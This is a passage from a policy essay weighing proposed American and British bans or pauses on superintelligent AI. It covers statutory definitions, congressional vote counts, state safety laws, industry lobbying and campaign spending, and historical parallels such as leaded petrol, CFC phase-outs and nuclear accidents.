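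A British ban alone would not reach very far. The draft exempts work done entirely abroad, so a developer could avoid the ban by moving its work out of Britain. Of the five leading developers, only Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain.

### Defining superintelligence in a statute

A criminal law should be clear enough that people can know in advance what could send them to prison. American courts can strike down a statute that is too vague for this, and Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the American bill still needs, among other things, a definition that survives constitutional scrutiny.

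"Exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" doesn't specify whether the human is an average adult or the best specialist in each field, or what counts as a domain. A prosecutor whose list of domains leaned towards mathematics, programming and exam questions might find that a 2026 model already met the definition, while a defence lawyer with an equally reasonable list that included negotiating a merger and teaching six-year-olds could find that the same model fell well short. The sponsors have already changed their wording. On 3 September their definition covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Three weeks later, it required a system to exceed human performance in most domains. The earlier version would have been much harder to reconcile with leaving today's best models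 in use.

The British definition avoids these questions but makes the legality of an AI depend on the strength of the state. A lawful system could become unlawful because the police and the army had let their network defences decay. "Circumvent" also sets a low threshold, since a program that reliably helped fraudsters evade the police would circumvent one of the listed authorities. People could then disagree about when a wave of fraud becomes serious damage to national security.

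The definition also doesn't require the AI to act on its own, although the draft's definitions of the four skills do. It could therefore cover a cyberweapon that stayed under its owner's control. An earlier amendment, which ControlAI and Sobel proposed to a cybersecurity bill, came closer to what people fear. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability.

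A more serious problem is that both definitions depend on what a system could do, and nobody can safely test whether an AI could defeat an army or disempower humanity. If the first proof is the event itself, the law comes too late to prevent it. The drafters seem to have understood this, which would explain why both bills rely so heavily on precursors that a court can hear evidence about, such as a model breaking into a computer.

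A ban on precursors to superintelligence would cover systems that already exist. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the American bill counts as a precursor any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six it lists. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Yet in announcing the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. By their own account, the bill would outlaw models now in use. Reason adds that the evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research.

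This is a strong objection to how the bill is drafted. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and the terms of the pause seem to leave released systems alone, so the sponsors probably do not intend to take away existing chatbots. A supporter of a plateau might still welcome the wider reading, since setting the limit below the capabilities of today's most advanced systems leaves a margin for error. But the sponsors would then need to win votes for a bill that takes away tools that half of Americans say are good for them personally.

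The British draft is similarly broad. It would make it an offence to try to materially improve one of the four skills, and a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too. ControlAI anticipated this, and its draft requires precautions against abilities that carry over from one field to another. A strict regulator could use that clause to freeze AI's general abilities at their present level.

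The clause on automated research has a gap. It covers AI systems that do research only if they work with "material autonomy", and a system does not count as doing so if a person has approved its aims and methods before each important stage. A company might stay outside the clause by having an employee approve a long list of an AI's proposals every morning. Under the draft, nominal human involvement does not count for the four skills, but there is no such rule for research.

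A compute threshold would be far easier to apply than any of this, but it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The American bill therefore lets the secretary adjust the number every year. A secretary unsympathetic to the pause could use the same power to raise the number until the pause covered nothing, without a vote in Congress.

Vagueness does less harm in a law that only requires testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, also defines superintelligence, but it would use the definition to decide what a federal testing programme should look for. Developers who deployed an advanced system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. If officials misclassified a harmless system, its developer would have to go through some unnecessary tests under this bill, but might go to prison under the Sanders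 and Casar bill.

### The votes in Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. From January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The outgoing Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted any guardrails to be voluntary and thought Congress less qualified to judge the technology than the people building it, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Democratic committee chairs will now control the agenda, so the ban's sponsors could at least get a hearing for their bill.

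A ban can pass the House with a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as a filibuster, and it takes 60 votes to stop them. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override the veto. The table shows how many Republican votes each step would take if every member voted, first with all Democrats in favour and then with one in five of them against.

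| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed, all Democrats in favour | Republicans needed, one Democrat in five against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 11 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 15 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 | 83 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 22 |

One in five is only an illustration. Neither chamber has voted on the ban, so it is unknown how many Democrats would vote for it. When an NPR interviewer asked Casar in September whether his colleagues supported the bill, he spoke of "significant amounts of support" but gave no number (transcript in WYSO, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*, 2026). Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, wants the ban and the pause at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day.

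Other prominent Democrats have proposed less. Ro Khanna of California plans a bill that would create a new agency and place independent auditors inside every leading laboratory. It would forbid AI that improves itself without human input, but only until the government set up safeguards. Two governors who may run for president, Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California, have backed regulation. Landes doubts that the party would unite behind 20-year prison sentences. Counting all 259 and 56 as votes for a ban would be optimistic.

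The filibuster is a smaller obstacle than a presidential veto. A majority of senators can change the Senate's rules, so Democrats could abolish the filibuster even if five of their own members voted against it. That would not help them override a veto, and Donald Trump will be president until January 2029.

Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He was announcing that his government would use "super intelligence" as its new name for AI in general, and he seemed unaware that the word had a technical meaning, so the remark is weaker evidence of opposition to a ban than it sounds. His Executive Order 14409 is stronger evidence, because it rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, which the Sanders and Casar bill would introduce. Still, he had softened a little by November. With his signature and every Democrat in favour, the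 sponsors would need 31 fewer Republican votes in the House and seven fewer in the Senate than they would need to override a veto.

Republican votes are possible, since most Republican voters polled by Data for Progress supported the bill. Elected Republicans have been less supportive. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky scoffed at the idea that China would follow if America limited itself, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.

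Casar has responded by looking for something smaller. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought that it might attract Republicans. It would be a serious restriction, because self-improvement is the route by which many people expect superintelligence to arrive. But Casar wants the restriction only until there is "better control on the situation", and Khanna's ban would be temporary too. So the versions with the best chance of passing are pauses, and neither would stop human researchers from reaching superintelligence more slowly. (The drafters would also have some work to do. Reason notes that the Sanders and Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.)

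The 2028 elections will decide the presidency, the whole House and a third of the Senate. A president who favoured a ban could sign one from January 2029, but it would first need 60 votes in the Senate, or 51 if the majority abolished the filibuster. At the recent pace, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index would by then be more than 30 points higher than in September 2026. The danger would probably have grown too, and so would the benefits given up by stopping further progress.

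Abolishing the filibuster to pass a ban would also make the ban easier to repeal. With the filibuster in place, repeal would take 60 votes in the Senate, just as enactment does, so the ban would be fairly safe from a narrow majority of opponents. Without it, a later Congress and president who opposed the ban could repeal it with only 51 Senate votes. That risk may be worth taking for a pause of a few years, but a plateau has to outlast many changes of government.

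### What has passed

Legislatures have passed weaker laws while the proposed bans are pending. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July that also requires annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, as Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

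None of these laws forbids building anything, and their penalties are much smaller than those in the bans. The New York law's maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company it covers, compared with 10% in ControlAI's draft.

Voters have gone further than state legislators in one respect, by stopping construction. According to Landes, about 45 measures on data centres were on local ballots in November 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

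One could see all this as the beginning of a ban. The state laws have become stricter. California requires incident reports within 15 days, New York requires them within 72 hours, and Illinois requires audits. Each law creates officials and records that a ban would need, and the incident reports might also supply evidence that changes minds. The data-centre votes restrict compute, the input that is easiest to control, whatever the voters' reasons. Sanders, for one, connects opposition to data centres with AI safety. In March 2026, six months before he introduced the ban, he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a federal moratorium on AI data centres. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presented the moratorium as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity".

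But weaker measures can also replace a ban by removing people's reasons for wanting one. The AI Policy Institute's poll supports this reading, since voters preferred a ban to no rules but safety standards to a ban, and were less keen to ban a local data centre if it came with safeguards. Every law that sets some standards therefore makes a ban look less necessary. Companies can answer complaints about electricity bills by paying for their own power, and the White House has already obtained voluntary commitments from them on power supply and infrastructure costs. A developer that one county turns away can also build in another.

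The second reading seems clearly better for the data-centre votes. People who object to noise and higher bills have no reason to object to a quiet data centre that doesn't raise their bills, however dangerous the model inside it. Their votes could delay a few training runs and give politicians a reason to talk about AI, but they are weak evidence that people want a plateau.

The state laws are harder to judge. They have become stricter about supervising development, but a government can supervise development very strictly without prohibiting any of it. Even the Sanders and Casar bill relies on charters and approvals for everything short of superintelligence. Congress could compromise by keeping the bill's department and dropping its ban, and many of the bill's supporters would probably feel that they had won. Audits are the form of supervision most likely to lead to a prohibition, because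 an auditor may find that a developer cannot control what it has built. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, and such a finding would force legislators to choose between asking for better safeguards and telling the company to stop.

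## The interests that favour continued development

Legislators choosing between asking for better safeguards and telling a company to stop will hear mostly from people who would lose by stopping. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest don't automatically act on it, because each of them gets the benefit whether or not they helped to win it. This free-rider problem grows with the size of the group, so a few companies that each stand to lose a fortune will usually organise better than millions of people who would gain from the same law.

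Suppose a ban would cost each of five AI companies $200 billion. Any one of them would profit from spending $100 million to oppose the ban if this cut the ban's chance of passing by more than 0.05 percentage points. A person who fears extinction also has a great deal at stake, but a donation of $100 would hardly change the odds, and the ban would protect that person whether or not they donated. Most of the people a plateau would protect have not been born, so they can't give anything.

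Olson allowed that a large group can still organise if its members get something for joining, as they do in many trade unions, or if one member cares enough to pay for everyone.

### What each party would give up

Companies and their investors would lose the most money. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, has been telling investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. That is roughly a quarter of the world's annual economic output. It is hard to see how anyone could earn that much from present models. The figure makes sense only if AI comes to do a large part of the paid work people now do.

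Debt makes it harder to slow down, because a company that has borrowed to build data centres owes interest whether or not its next model is any good. Reuters reported in November, in an article on a Bank of England warning, that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The essay *We Should Slow Down* (2026) blames the pace of development on competition and on the companies' need to pay their debts and justify their valuations. Quartz reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

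Governments share in the gains through taxes, jobs and rising share prices. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that by late 2025 AI was a major driver of the American stock market and the chipmaker Nvidia had become the first company worth $5 trillion. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that in November David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, warned that a "reversal" on AI investment could cause a recession. Countries with no leading developer want the investment too. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who supports a moratorium, complains in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that nations are competing desperately for the AI companies' money.

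Armed forces have a more mixed interest. Hunt concedes that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage from superintelligence, but points out that they could lose control of their own systems. Armed forces have no use for weapons that disobey, but they would probably want the strongest AI that still obeys, and they would keep trying to find out how strong that can be.

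Researchers would lose work that many of them love, but they are divided. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026). They could return to their research after such a delay, but a plateau would end it.

More than a billion people use AI. They would lose little under the mildest ban, and they are about as scattered as the people a ban would protect. On Olson's account, they should therefore be a weak lobby. However, AI companies could organise these users easily, since the companies' chatbots already reach them every day.

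### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

Contrary to a simple reading of Olson, the industry's money did not overwhelm the other side's in the November elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, while Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million.

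At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These results are weak evidence of which side spent better, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who had no particular record on AI.

Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for the House. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Leading the Future lost some of its own support as a result of the win. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation after the company's employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again.

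Both networks mostly stayed out of the general election. The Intercept found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races (cited in HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). In one exception, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

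The money also didn't reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. But the industry doesn't need much agreement to stop a federal law, which NDTV Profit points out is far easier than passing one.

These totals also leave out a lot of money from people with a stake in AI. By Miller and colleagues' count, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mostly to Republicans. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI is one of the leading developers, spent more than $445 million, though he has many interests besides AI.

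Most importantly for a plateau, neither network wants one. Public First's fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. This is Olson's exception, in which one member of a large group cares enough to pay for the rest. But Anthropic pays for the policy it wants, which is supervised development. Many voters tell pollsters they would ban superintelligence, but nobody seems to have spent on that scale for them.

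### What the companies' leaders ask for

Several leaders of AI companies say they would like to go slower if their rivals did too. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if every other big AI company would pause too. "I think so," he replied (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In July, according to Semafor, he proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks.

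In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, prompted by AI's growing part in building its successors and by the attack on Hugging Face. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company, then common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability. He said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake.

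The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all endorsed the essay, though Musk's endorsement was weak. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger of losing control of a system inside the company that built it.

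In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is close to what Casar wants from his "skinny bill". A coalition for that restriction might therefore include some of the industry, but it would not support a plateau.

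Critics suspect self-interest when leading AI companies call for a slowdown. Karpf observes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and Reece, in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, finds it convenient for a company to favour a pause during which its billions in revenue would continue. Whether a leading company gains from a halt depends on how the rule works. A ban on all new training would preserve its lead, while a ceiling on capability would let rivals catch up and sell the same thing more cheaply. A leading company could therefore gain from a short slowdown and lose from a permanent ceiling. What the leaders ask for is consistent with self-interest, but also with the reasons they give, which may well be sincere.

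Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, objects in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction. This is too strong, since researchers might use the extra time to find a way to control superintelligent AI. If they didn't, the world would face the same danger a year or two later.

The response to Amodei's essay also suggests a limit to Olson's explanation. The companies with the most to lose asked to be slowed down, and Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). If corporate lobbying were all that kept development going, the companies' request should have counted for more. An essay in Common Dreams attributes Trump's position to the stock market and fear of a downturn. That is a guess about his motives, but a plausible one. If it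 is right, a government can have its own interest in rapid progress, separate from that of the companies.

### How a point of no return would come about

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in restricting a new technology. It is easy to restrict early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that restricting it is slow and expensive.

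Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous AI, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He may be right about the science, but in the years it took to gather that evidence, the companies also acquired investors, creditors and users, who now have reasons to resist a pause.

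The mildest ban would let people keep the AI they already depend on, so it is not obvious why the dependence that Cappelen and colleagues fear would make further development hard to resist. But dependence on present AI could become dependence on better AI in at least three ways.

One interest that favours continued development is security. A bank that uses AI to defend its computers needs a defence at least as good as the attack, so it can't accept a freeze unless it trusts that attackers' AI is frozen too. Another interest comes from the loss of skills. A company that has handed its accounts to an AI may no longer employ anyone who could do them, and when the AI makes mistakes, the easiest remedy is a better AI. The last interest is financial. If future models never came, lenders that had counted on growth from them would face defaults, and governments would miss out on tax revenue they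 had expected.

Each of these increases what society would have to give up to ban powerful AI, though none makes a ban impossible. The increase is probably gradual, so "point of no return" may be a misleading name. Society could reach a stage at which no elected government would accept the sacrifice, even though nobody had decided to go there.

### Leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals

People have given up harmful products long after adopting them widely. American companies began selling petrol with a lead additive in 1923. Within two years, workers making the additive had died of lead poisoning and public-health scientists had warned about exhaust fumes. Leaded petrol was still easy to restrict then, but the industry prevailed, and nearly all drivers used it for the next half-century. The United States started to phase it out in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars,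 Algeria, stopped in 2021.

Leaded petrol could be phased out because drivers only needed fuel that burned smoothly, and refiners could produce that with other additives and better refining. Carmakers also began fitting catalytic converters to meet new smog rules. Lead ruins these converters, so a powerful, concentrated industry now wanted unleaded petrol on sale.

Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam when chemists warned about them in 1974. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when it looked likely again. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. The following year DuPont announced that it would stop making them, and it went on to sell replacements. Where no substitute was ready, as with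 asthma inhalers, governments allowed exemptions. The threat of regulation had thus helped produce the substitutes that made the rules easier to accept.

These cases are good evidence that wide adoption alone doesn't create a point of no return, but they are less encouraging about the demand for more powerful AI. Someone who uses AI to draft letters can keep using the present model instead of the next one. An army that wants to outfight its rival and an investor who is counting on AI to replace most office work have no such substitute, because they want the extra capability itself. The phase-outs were also slow. Leaded petrol was on sale for 98 years, a delay that the world survived.

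Supporters of a plateau would also need an ally like the carmakers. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, propose organised labour. If AI destroyed jobs quickly, they argue, unions could mobilise workers across borders to demand a freeze, and people would find mass unemployment harder to dismiss than an accident that engineers could fix. Unions also fit Olson's theory, since they have already solved the problem of getting large numbers of people to contribute.

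Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that their proposal depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If the losses are gradual, workers may blame themselves, and governments can placate them with small concessions. Businesses have so far adopted AI rather slowly. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that advocates of a ban might even oppose measures that reduce the harm to workers, which they admit is ethically dubious. This tactic might also fail, because workers who found out would have little reason to trust the advocates. And a union that wants to protect jobs might settle for limits on using AI at work, leaving companies free to keep researching it.

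### Whether existing AI would be enough

Advocates of a ban reply that people would give up less than it seems. Miotti would prohibit only superintelligence and let other AI development continue. Aguirre would keep what he calls Tool AI, which people can reliably control because it does not combine high autonomy, generality and capability. He thinks such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI, since users have barely begun to exploit existing systems and many of the best scientific systems are narrow. He accepts that cures for some diseases would come later, and considers this a real drawback. But rushing could lose everything, and the benefits would still be available once society knows how to obtain them safely.

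That is a good argument for a pause. It is weaker for a plateau, which might never end, because we could permanently lose whatever only more powerful AI could provide. Even under a pause, some people would die waiting. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

Opponents of a ban can also answer that investors have already paid for future gains. When investors value a company by its share of a $30 trillion market, they are counting on more than what its chatbot can do today. A ban that left every existing model running could still wipe out much of the industry's value, along with some of the savings and tax revenue that depend on share prices. Leaving existing AI in use would therefore not be enough to win over opponents. These losses don't show that a ban would be wrong, since investors take risks knowingly and have no right to profit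 from endangering others.

Governments have sometimes paid such opponents to give way. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament paid £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, to the slave owners and nothing to the enslaved. Governments could not afford similar compensation for AI at recent share prices, since Nvidia alone has been worth about as much as the American government collects in a year. A stock-market crash would change this, because investors who had already taken their losses would have less to defend. It might also persuade the public that AI had been overrated and that a ban was unnecessary.

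Sterri and Skjelbred argue that companies can't raise the enormous sums that advanced AI needs without a credible prospect of profit. They also warn that if a ban covered only the use of AI, investors could keep funding research while they worked to get the ban lifted. Investors who believed that a ban on development was permanent would take their losses and put their money elsewhere, and the lobby against it would shrink. A pause is easier to pass than a plateau, but investors who expected the ban to end in a few years would have more reason to keep funding laboratories and campaign groups.

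## What past accidents did to technologies

Companies with a lot to lose can usually defeat a ban while the danger is hypothetical, but they might fail in the month after a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that accidents may already have produced cultural plateaus in other fields. By their account, the Hindenburg fire ended the development of airships, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made nuclear reactors much harder to build. They add that Covid-19 led to calls for a global accord on pandemics. They offer these examples briefly and say the subject needs careful study. The examples are rather weak, and there are better ones.

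### How a disaster changes policy

The standard account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He found that governments notice problems, look for solutions and choose among them in separate processes, which he called streams. In the problem stream, many problems compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, the balance between parties and the pressure from interest groups. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon built on a 1972 theory of organisations in which people look for problems to fit their solutions as often as the reverse.

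Major change becomes possible when the streams meet, so that people recognise a problem, a proposal is ready and politicians want to act, all at the same time. Kingdon called this a window of opportunity. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows close before anyone can use them, because attention moves to another problem. There is rarely time to design a solution from scratch, so supporters may need to prepare one beforehand.

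Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a disaster that opens a window for policy change. Thomas Birkland, who has studied these events since the 1990s, narrowed the term to events that are sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of future harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. He calls them *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), he says that the effects usually appear within two years, and that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but cannot make policy by itself.

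Congress had argued about oil-spill law for years without result when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

Many disasters change nothing, however. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of American school shootings, which get enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. Governments also pass laws that do little more than send extra money to existing programmes. Opportunities to change policy tend to come after experience of a problem has accumulated, so a single event usually isn't enough.

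The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 why attention fades. People are alarmed when they discover a problem, then lose interest once they learn what it would cost to solve. Birkland concludes that supporters of a new law have to hurry, while its opponents need only delay until everyone is discussing the costs.

### Three Mile Island and American reactors

In March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Cappelen and colleagues find it incredible that, although the accident injured no one, nobody has since built an American nuclear plant "from scratch".

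That statement is true only of plants on new sites. Georgia Power's Vogtle 3, which the Associated Press described as the first new American reactor "built from scratch in decades", started commercial operation in July 2023. Vogtle 4 followed in 2024, completing an 11-year project, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024). Both stand beside two older reactors. Construction also continued after 1979, though the statement could suggest otherwise, as utilities finished dozens of reactors they had already begun. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee went on line in 2016, 43 years after work on it started, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

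The figures in EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003* show what happened to orders.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Working reactors at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 |

Orders for new reactors had almost ceased before the accident. Utilities had also cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978, over 40% of the total they would cancel by 2003. In the second half of 1974 alone, they postponed about half of the country's nuclear projects because of worsening finances and lower demand forecasts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

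Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, explain the collapse mainly by economics. Utilities had planned for electricity demand to grow by about 7% a year, but after the oil shocks it grew by about 3%. By the early 1980s they had at least 30% more capacity than they needed at peak times, compared with the usual 15 to 20%. Interest rates reached about 20%, which was ruinous for projects that took a decade to build. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, though none of them had a comparable accident.

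Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead, in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, that the accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American fleet. The table is hard to reconcile with the claim that the accident started the slump, or that it halted growth in the following decade, when the number of working reactors rose by 43. The table doesn't explain why the slump lasted so long. Interest rates fell in the 1980s, and some utilities might have ordered reactors again if the accident hadn't happened. Federal regulators also tightened reactor safety rules between 1979 and 1985, though federal law never prohibited building reactors. So the accident probably prolonged a decline it hadn't caused, which is a much smaller effect than a plateau requires.

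### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums the next year, and Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990. The Soviet Union went on using the three undamaged reactors at Chernobyl. Ukraine took them over when it became independent and ran the last one until December 2000.

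Fukushima allows a better comparison because three large nuclear programmes faced news of the same accident at once. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the cooling at the Japanese plant, and three of its reactors melted down.

Germany gave up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors only months before. Within days of the accident it ordered the oldest ones shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close them all by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, slightly late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

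In Japan, where the accident happened, all reactors were idle by May 2012. The government decided to aim for phasing out nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, but it lost an election in December 2012, and its successor dropped the aim. The first reactor to meet new safety rules restarted in 2015. In mid-2026, 18 Japanese reactors were still in long-term outage, according to Green (2026), in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*.

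China suspended approvals for new nuclear plants for about a year and a half, inspected its existing ones, and resumed approvals in late 2012 under stricter rules. It had 36 reactors under construction at the start of 2026, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*.

Kingdon's streams explain these differences fairly well. The three governments recognised the same problem, but only Germany had a complete solution ready. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, so Merkel mostly had to return to it. Germany also had a large anti-nuclear movement and an important state election two weeks after the accident, after which the Greens led the new state government. Japan has little fuel of its own and had to import more gas and coal while its reactors stood idle. China's leaders needed electricity for a fast-growing economy, faced no election and could control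 how the media covered the accident. Birkland adds that a large event becomes a symbol, which people interpret to suit their aims. German campaigners saw Fukushima as proof that even a rich, careful country could not run reactors safely, while a Chinese official could just as easily conclude that Japan had built its sea wall too low.

Interest in nuclear power has revived in the 2020s, but much less is being built than the announcements suggest. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the world's nuclear capacity would more than triple by 2050 if every country met its targets, according to World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* (2026). In 2023, more than 20 governments pledged to triple capacity by 2050. Quiggin (2026), in *The state of nuclear power in 2026*, counts only one final investment decision as a result, for two reactors at Sizewell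 in England. Green, a critic of the industry, notes that output outside China was 14% lower in 2025 than in 2006. Over the past twenty years, China has added about 50 reactors, while the rest of the world has lost about 50.

Some places that gave up nuclear power are reconsidering. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025 and has since taken steps towards reversing its phase-out, according to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026). The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which ran until 2019, may also reopen. In 2024 its owner agreed to restart it to supply power for Microsoft's data centres.

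Nuclear power therefore hasn't plateaued in the relevant sense. Germany's decision protects Germans from accidents in German reactors whatever China does, but a German ban on powerful AI would hardly protect them if China or America kept building it.

### The Hindenburg and the aeroplane

The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, and 36 people died. Newsreel cameras filmed it. Germany ended its passenger service, and no airline has since carried passengers across an ocean by airship.

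Development continued for a while after the accident. The Zeppelin company finished a sister ship, which flew from September 1938 until the following summer. The company had wanted to fill it with helium, which doesn't burn, but the United States had nearly all the world's helium and refused to sell it to the Nazi government. In 1940 Hermann Göring had the ship scrapped for its metal.

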